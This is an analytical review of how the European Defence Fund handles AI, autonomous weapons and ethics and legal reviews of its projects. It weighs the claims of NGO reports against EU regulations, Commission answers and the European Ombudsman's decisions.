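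"Threat assessment" software, which ranks ships or vehicles by how dangerous they look, deserves more attention than it has received. It strongly influences what the crew fires at, even though it does not fire weapons itself. Brunet wants every project to state whether its systems can react by themselves to unexpected situations, in which cases, and how. The Commission could provide this information without revealing a system's design.

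He also takes the answers to mean that COUNTERACT will not use AI. But nobody asked about AI in that project, so the Commission's silence doesn't show whether the project will use it. His complaint about EU HYDEF is even weaker. He finds it hardly credible to design an interceptor now for threats from 2035 onwards, but major weapons routinely take more than a decade to develop.

### The exclusion of autonomous weapons

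The Fund's regulation places one explicit limit on autonomy. Article 10(6), which also rules out support for products that international law prohibits, excludes lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack them, where the strikes are "against humans". The EU may still fund "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

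Read literally, the word "possibility" lets the EU fund a weapon that an operator can control, even if the operator can also set it to choose targets by itself. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist whom Brunet quotes, proposed a stricter rule at the United Nations in 2018, under which designers must make weapons incapable of operating without meaningful human control. The words "against humans" also narrow the exclusion, so a weapon that attacks radars, vehicles or other drones by itself seems to fall outside it, although vehicles usually have people in them. The EU can still fund remotely piloted armed drones, self-navigating vehicles and software that recommends targets for a person to approve.

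Anna Turek's *The European Defence Fund: autonomous weapons and the EU budget* (2024) gives a more favourable reading. Turek, a lawyer at the European Parliament, wrote it in a personal capacity for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons. She describes the regulation as the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. All 27 governments voted for it, including some that reject the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Having accepted the phrase in EU law, they will find it harder to call it unworkable elsewhere.

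Turek also acknowledges that the exclusion applies only to EU money, not to national programmes, that its exceptions need further study, and that the text "should not be seen as an end point". She recommends that the Fund's officials explain publicly how they apply the test. Without such an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the test has ever changed a project.

In the final chapter of the 2022 report, Joaquín Rodríguez Alvarez says that the European Parliament's calls for a ban on autonomous weapons were ignored. This is not entirely right, because the Parliament did get this exclusion, though not an international ban. The Commission's original proposal had mentioned such weapons only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's binding articles.

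Rodríguez Alvarez is right that the EU's general law on AI does not fill the gap. He quotes the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which exempted systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The final 2024 Act kept the exemption and extended it to defence and national security. Its rules on testing, documentation and human oversight do not apply to purely military systems. They can apply if a civilian authority uses the same product, which could matter for a border drone like LOTUS. No EU law sets technical standards for AI in weapons, but the laws of war still apply to any weapon, so TNI's conclusion that military AI is "virtually unregulated" goes too far.

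### Error, explanation and the human check

Centre Delàs objects to military AI because, it argues, every AI system makes some mistakes, and in combat mistakes kill people. It adds that nobody can fully explain why a neural network produced a particular result, so an investigator may be unable to establish what went wrong or who is to blame. A human operator is supposed to catch the errors, but the centre argues that automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, weakens that safeguard.

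The first step depends on whether AI systems make more mistakes than soldiers, a comparison the centre does not make. Soldiers also misidentify targets, and if an AI system made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced, its error rate would count in its favour. Concerns about explanation and accountability are harder to answer this way. A court can question a soldier or examine the soldier's orders, but it cannot get a comparable account from a neural network. The commander who decides to deploy the system is still responsible, but it becomes harder to show that the commander should have foreseen a particular failure.

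The Commission's answers on EPIIC and EICACS rely on the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an independent expert group presented in 2019. The guidelines rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Rodríguez Alvarez objects that a weapon cannot satisfy a principle against causing harm. Brunet objects that compliance is not enough, because deep-learning systems are not completely reliable, reproducible or explainable. But complying with the guidelines requires exactly those qualities. If he is right about the technology, a stronger objection would be that such systems cannot fully comply, and that the Commission should explain what it means by monitoring their compliance.

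Rodríguez Alvarez illustrates automation bias with the American Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in the first days of the war, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. This was about ten days after the first case, not three as he writes. He also describes the crews as relying on AI, but the Patriot of 2003 classified aircraft by programmed rules rather than by anything learned from data, so it was automated but not AI in today's sense.

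These corrections barely weaken his argument. Trained people with the power to hold fire trusted a wrong classification under time pressure, and that can happen with any kind of software. The example also shows a weakness in Article 10(6) that the centre could emphasise more. The article's exception protects defensive countermeasures, and Patriot is a defensive system. The regulation is therefore most permissive about defence against incoming missiles, when a person has the least time to check the computer.

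Brunet overstates his case when he suggests that PYTHIA, SOLOMON and three other pilot projects may conflict with European law because they include automated assistance or decision support. His chapter describes PYTHIA and SOLOMON as studies of technology forecasting and supply risks. They might waste money by giving bad advice, but they would not select targets. ESC2, which designs a military command system, is a better example.

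Some of the 2022 report's claims about what AI can recognise are out of date. Rodríguez Alvarez wrote that AI could not tell a dog from a doughnut or a tank from a tractor, citing sources from 2017 and 2018. In 2026 widely available models do this easily in ordinary photographs. One of those sources was actually about researchers who fooled an image classifier by altering real road signs. Such deliberate deception still matters in war, where the enemy has every reason to try it. Telling a military gathering from a wedding, another of his examples, is harder because it requires judging who the people are and what they intend, which may not be clear from an image to either a machine or a person.

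He also cites the campaign group Big Brother Watch's 2018 finding that only 5 per cent of British police facial-recognition matches were correct, and calls this a 95 per cent error rate. The 95 per cent is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of faces the system got wrong. Suppose a camera scans 10,000 people, ten of whom are wanted. If it spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it produces nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 8 per cent are right. The same arithmetic applies when a system looks for a few fighters among many civilians. Better recognition reduces the problem, but even a very accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. This supports the centre's case better than the doughnut example does, and it will not date as quickly.

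### AI and drones in the 2024 and 2025 calls

Unmanned systems have become more central to the Fund since the centre's last project study. Defense News' *European Defence Fund funnels money to drones, hypersonic defense, AI* (2025) lists two among the 2024 call's flagship projects: Eurosweep, an unmanned minesweeping system, and iMUGS2, which will test unmanned ground vehicles. iMUGS2 bears out Brunet's expectation that the pilots were preparing for later work. Another project in the call develops small AI-driven drones. According to the European Commission's *European Defence Fund* (2025), the Commission was still signing grant agreements for these projects in December 2025, so there is little yet to inspect beyond their aims.

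Projects in the 2025 call also cover AI, cyber defence, sensors and drones, with air and missile defence and counter-drone systems among the flagship areas, according to CSDS (2026), a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The exception for defensive countermeasures is likely to matter most in those last two areas. Defense News' *EU pumps over 1 billion into defense R&D centered around Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the call's documents refer repeatedly to the lessons of Ukraine. Ukrainian organisations can now take part as subcontractors and as recipients of money passed on by a consortium, which brings in people with recent experience of drone warfare.

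## How projects are checked for ethics and law, and what the public may see

Centre Delàs's worries about AI and new weapons would matter less if outsiders could see that somebody properly checks each project before the EU pays for it. The centre says they can't, and that companies largely assess their own projects. This criticism fits EDIDP best. PADR had a real ethics review and the Fund has a fuller one, but the public sees little of what the reviewers find.

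### The ethics reviews in PADR

PADR applicants first assessed the ethical, legal and societal aspects of their own proposals. Three outside evaluators then read each proposal separately and remotely, and a consensus report gave it clearance or conditional clearance. The European Defence Agency, which ran PADR, did not name the evaluators. In the last chapter of TNI's 2022 report, Joaquín Rodríguez Alvarez objects that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the evaluators had the right skills or a conflict of interest.

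Vredesactie, a Belgian peace group, asked the agency for the documents. The agency found 24 files, 15 of them reports on individual proposals from 2017 and 2018. It released three files in full and blacked out parts of the other 21, citing personal data and commercial interests. TNI identified ten of the files as consensus reports. The reviewers gave clearance in six of those and conditional clearance in four. They marked seven proposals for possible misuse and nine as needing a later check.

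Rodríguez Alvarez calls this a box-ticking exercise, but reviewers who only wanted to approve projects would hardly have flagged seven out of ten for misuse. He also writes that the files contain no sign that anyone considered environmental damage, yet his own table of the ethics questions includes one on harm to the environment, animals or plants, which was answered yes in four reports.

The questions themselves are more open to criticism. Many suit civil research, such as whether a study uses volunteers or imports material from outside the EU. The misuse question is about criminals and terrorists, so it does not cover harm an army might do by using the finished weapon as intended. No question dealt with AI beyond data protection.

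TNI dates Vredesactie's request to 2020 and treats the redactions as final. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1529/2019/MIG*, the group made its request in April 2019, and the agency later gave it "almost unrestricted access" to the reports on funded projects. Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, had proposed this in November 2019 after her staff inspected the originals. She reasoned that the public has a right to know about projects it pays for, whereas publicity could harm applicants who received no funding. She agreed that each evaluator's individual assessment should stay secret, because publishing it could expose them to pressure. She also found that some reports contained specific comments on a project's weaknesses and the safeguards it needed. The reviews therefore had more substance than the redacted versions showed, which Rodríguez Alvarez seems to have used.

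### A yes or no in EDIDP

EDIDP had more than five times PADR's budget but no ethics review, though its rules made compliance with international law a condition of funding. Applicants declared that their proposals complied, and the Commission and outside experts checked this against the details of each project. In May 2020 Vredesactie asked to see the checks. The Commission found documents on 40 proposals and refused to release them, citing military matters and commercial interests.

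The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1839/2020/OAM*, from March 2021, explained that there was very little to release. O'Reilly's staff inspected a small sample, including two proposals and one expert's assessment. They found that a project officer had recorded compliance by putting an X in a cell. The Commission confirmed that nobody wrote down the reasons for a positive answer. O'Reilly called the lack of a detailed assessment "a cause for some concern". TNI quotes that remark but leaves out her main findings, that the refusal was reasonable and that there was no maladministration. She saw no point in asking for the Xs to be released, since the public already knew that the Commission considered the funded projects lawful.

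The box-ticking charge is literally true here. The experts may have thought hard about each case, but nobody can now check whether they did. Rodríguez Alvarez overstates the case when he writes that the absence of an ethics review "clearly violates" international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. That law obliges states to examine new weapons, but it does not require a grant programme to hold an ethics review.

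### Article 7 and the Fund's own review

Article 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sets out the Fund's procedure:

1. The consortium completes an ethics self-assessment.
2. The Commission, with independent experts, screens the proposal for serious ethical issues.
3. Where appropriate, a proposal with such issues goes through a fuller ethics assessment.
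4. The grant agreement sets conditions for any ethically sensitive work.

The Commission must reject proposals it considers ethically unacceptable. It must also make the procedure "as transparent as possible" and cover it in its interim evaluation.

The review has improved a lot on paper, although Brunet writes that the problems of the pilots have not improved and even tend to worsen. EDIDP had no comparable review, and PADR had no comparable questions about AI. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, as Turek describes it, applicants must state which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. For software that supports human decisions, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control. MEPs asked similar questions about the six sampled projects and mostly got no useful answer. If the applicants filled in the form properly, the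 Commission already had much of the information that it did not give the MEPs.

ENAAT objects that outside experts can hardly reach a different view of a project from the applicant's if they have only the applicant's word for it. The experts do see the whole proposal as well as the self-assessment, but the applicant wrote both. Self-assessment is a sensible start because the people designing a project know it best. But an applicant who plays down a problem may avoid the fuller assessment. The Commission could check for this by fully assessing a random sample of the proposals that passed the screening.

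The guidance also "highly" recommends an ethics adviser or advisory board for projects with significant ethical risks. Brunet thinks the recommendation applies to every project in his sample except COUNTERACT, which develops medicines. The Commission can make it a requirement, but he found no assurance that it had.

### ENAAT's request of 2024

On 28 May 2024 ENAAT asked for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects from the Fund's first two calls, and on the procedures behind it. According to Brunet, the Commission replied on 24 June that the request concerned only four documents. One was the guide for applicants, which was already public. The others were two guidance notes on international humanitarian law, from November 2021 and November 2023, and a paper on methodology. The Commission refused to release these three on the grounds that disclosure would seriously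 undermine its decision-making. ENAAT appealed the next day, arguing that the public has an overriding interest in knowing that the EU develops new weapons lawfully. On 1 August the Commission's Secretariat-General agreed and ordered the defence department to release all three.

Brunet was disappointed by the documents, which he describes as basically a list of treaties and references that doesn't meet the minimum requirements for a proper ethical assessment.

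The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews shows what such a list leaves out. TNI summarises the guide's three steps. Reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary law bans or restricts the weapon. They then ask whether its normal or expected use would comply with the general rules of war, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. If no rule covers the weapon, they consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

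A list of treaties helps mainly with the first step, and Rodríguez Alvarez accepts that no treaty bans the kinds of technology the pilot programmes funded. For example, a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it doesn't ban a high-power laser designed to burn drones, like the one behind the PADR project TALOS. A reviewer would still need to ask what the beam might do to a nearby pilot's eyes, and when a crew should hold fire.

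Brunet cites the June refusal as evidence of secrecy in his analysis of the Commission's answers, without repeating that the Commission reversed it less than six weeks later. ENAAT has a better complaint, because it had asked for the reviews of individual projects and none of the four documents was such a review. O'Reilly's view in the PADR case that reports on funded projects should be open helps ENAAT but does not settle the matter, because she was weighing commercial interests in that case. In the EDIDP case, she accepted that publishing project details could harm defence. A short summary of the ethical issues and the conditions imposed could leave those details out.

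### No rejections and no excluded companies

In June 2023 Özlem Demirel asked the Commission whether it had ever found a project ethically unacceptable and therefore modified, suspended or rejected it. Commissioner Thierry Breton answered almost ten months later, in a reply that Brunet reprints. He wrote that the Commission had rejected none of the proposals with conditional ethics clearance, because the applicants had met the conditions while preparing their grant agreements.

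This could mean that the review works, because it corrects projects before any money is paid, or that the conditions are too mild to stop anything. Conditional clearance implies that a project is acceptable once the applicant meets the conditions, and few consortia would give up tens of millions of euros rather than appoint an adviser or rewrite a plan. Breton's answer also leaves out proposals that failed to get even conditional clearance, so it does not show that the Commission has never rejected one on ethical grounds.

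The number of conditional clearances would be more informative, and the conditions themselves even more so. The Commission confirmed that the grant agreement for EPIIC, the fighter-cockpit project, contains ethical conditions, but did not say what they are. A condition that made the consortium drop an automatic function would be good evidence that the review can force substantial changes to a project, while one about consent forms for test pilots would be much weaker evidence.

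Brunet also doubts that the Commission seriously applied the rules for excluding companies. It excluded none from the 2021 call under the Financial Regulation, the EU's general law on spending, although several large recipients have faced corruption cases. Those rules usually require a final judgment or official decision against a company, and they allow the company to show that it has since reformed. A careful check could therefore end with no exclusions. But Airbus had settled bribery charges only the year before the call, and the Commission should be able to explain why the company still qualified. The Fund's own eligibility test, in Article 9 of its regulation, concerns where companies are based and who controls them.

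### Who has to review a new weapon

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Rodríguez Alvarez argues in the TNI report that the EU's reliance on self-assessment passes this duty to companies.

A form filled in by a company does not legally release any government from the protocol, and a state that buys the weapon must still review it. Rodríguez Alvarez notes that Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands have bodies for such reviews.

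Whether the EU itself has such a duty is disputed, since it is not a party to the Geneva Conventions. Rodríguez Alvarez replies that the International Court of Justice regards humanitarian law as customary law, which binds the EU without a signature. This argument holds for the basic rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians, but it does not establish that the review procedure in Article 36 is also customary law, and lawyers disagree about whether it is.

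His charge is more convincing about what may happen in practice. Article 36 covers study and development, so states should review a weapon before they are ready to buy it. But when companies from several countries design one with EU money, each government may assume that the review is someone else's job. The risk is greatest in research, which needs no national money. For prototypes and later stages, the Fund's rule about two interested governments gives them a reason to start a review. If they don't, the self-assessment and the Commission's screening may be the only checks until the design is finished and changes are expensive.

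Breton's answer to Demirel did not clear this up. Demirel had asked for the specific steps, and Breton gave none. He wrote that the Commission ensures projects comply with Article 36, and that the Fund's regulation requires this. Article 7 of the regulation requires compliance with international law in general and does not mention Article 36. A project also cannot comply with Article 36, because the article requires states to carry out a review. Breton may have meant that governments had done the reviews, or only that the Commission's experts saw nothing unlawful. The Commission could ask the governments behind each development project when they will review the weapon, and publish the dates.

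### The experts and the proposed civilian committees

Brunet wants independent civilian ethics committees to examine the Fund's projects, particularly all their AI systems. The committees would exclude anyone from the military or from organisations with an interest in the arms business.

The Commission already uses outside experts. It normally publishes their names, but the Fund's regulation keeps them secret. The European Ombudsman ended an inquiry into the experts' independence in December 2024, the month Brunet's report appeared. She found that the Commission relied largely on the experts' own declarations and did not systematically ask about family ties or shareholdings. Of roughly 300 candidates, 52 had declared a possible conflict of interest. Other conflicts emerged only after experts had opened the proposals, involving two evaluators and two ethics reviewers in the 2021 calls and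 four evaluators in the 2022 calls. The Commission moved them to other work or dropped them from the topic. It had not audited any of the experts. The Ombudsman's staff read nine internal notes on declared conflicts and found a systematic assessment in only two, although in all nine cases the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposals concerned.

The Commission has since tightened the rules, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission improves conflict of interest measures for experts evaluating European Defence Fund* (2025). It agreed to ask candidates about relatives with links to the defence industry and about direct investments in defence companies. It will also keep structured records and improve its software for finding undeclared conflicts. These changes address part of Brunet's complaint, but outsiders still have to trust the Commission to apply them. Publishing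 the experts' professions and fields, without names, would at least show how many are engineers, lawyers or ethicists.

Secrecy need not rule out civilian committees. The present experts are also outsiders, and they read sensitive proposals after getting a national security clearance and signing a non-disclosure declaration. Committee members could do the same, which would also protect commercial secrets. They could then publish a short reasoned opinion on each funded project and keep individual views private, much as O'Reilly proposed for PADR. But governments grant the clearances and might refuse them to the sharpest critics.

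Excluding everyone with a military background is harder to justify. Whether a weapon is lawful often depends on how soldiers will use it, and a committee without that knowledge could miss real dangers or see ones that don't exist. A civilian majority with military advisers would be better.

The committees would also need a workable standard. Brunet wants them to judge projects by the EU's founding values, including the promotion of peace. Rodríguez Alvarez appeals to the precautionary principle, which in his version requires the promoters of an activity to show that it will not harm health or the environment. Hardly any weapon could pass either test, so the committees would end up deciding whether the EU should fund weapons at all, which is a question for elected politicians. The laws of war and the requirement of meaningful human control would give the committees a narrower standard.

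### What the simplification laws changed

The EU has amended the Fund's regulation twice in the past year to speed up defence investment. Neither amendment appears to have weakened the written ethics checks, though both widened what the Fund can support.

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, adopted in December 2025, opened the Fund to Ukraine as an associated country, on the terms of Ukraine's association agreement with the EU. The eligibility rules therefore no longer count Ukrainian control of a company as control by an outside country. The regulation also allows shorter procedures for disruptive technology. It did not change the 2021 wording of Article 7.

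Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2026/2382* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian register of EU legislation, dates the second law to 21 October 2026. The compromise behind it, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not amend Article 7 or the exclusion of autonomous weapons. It removes a rule that stopped the Commission from handing project selection to another body. Article 7 still makes the Commission responsible for ethics screening, so the Commission and any such body would have to work closely together.

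In its July 2026 newsletter, ENAAT described deregulation as "progressing slowly but surely". That is a fair description of the simpler award procedures and the wider defence exemptions from chemicals law in the October package, but not of the ethics review.

The same package lets the Fund pay for tests in Ukraine, backdated to 1 January 2025. The original proposal mentioned testing on the battlefield, while the final recitals refer to "realistic operational conditions". A test close to the fighting could put civilians at risk, or turn into an attack on real people. Under Article 7, the rules for such a test belong in the grant agreement. The Commission did not disclose the ethical conditions in EPIIC's grant agreement.
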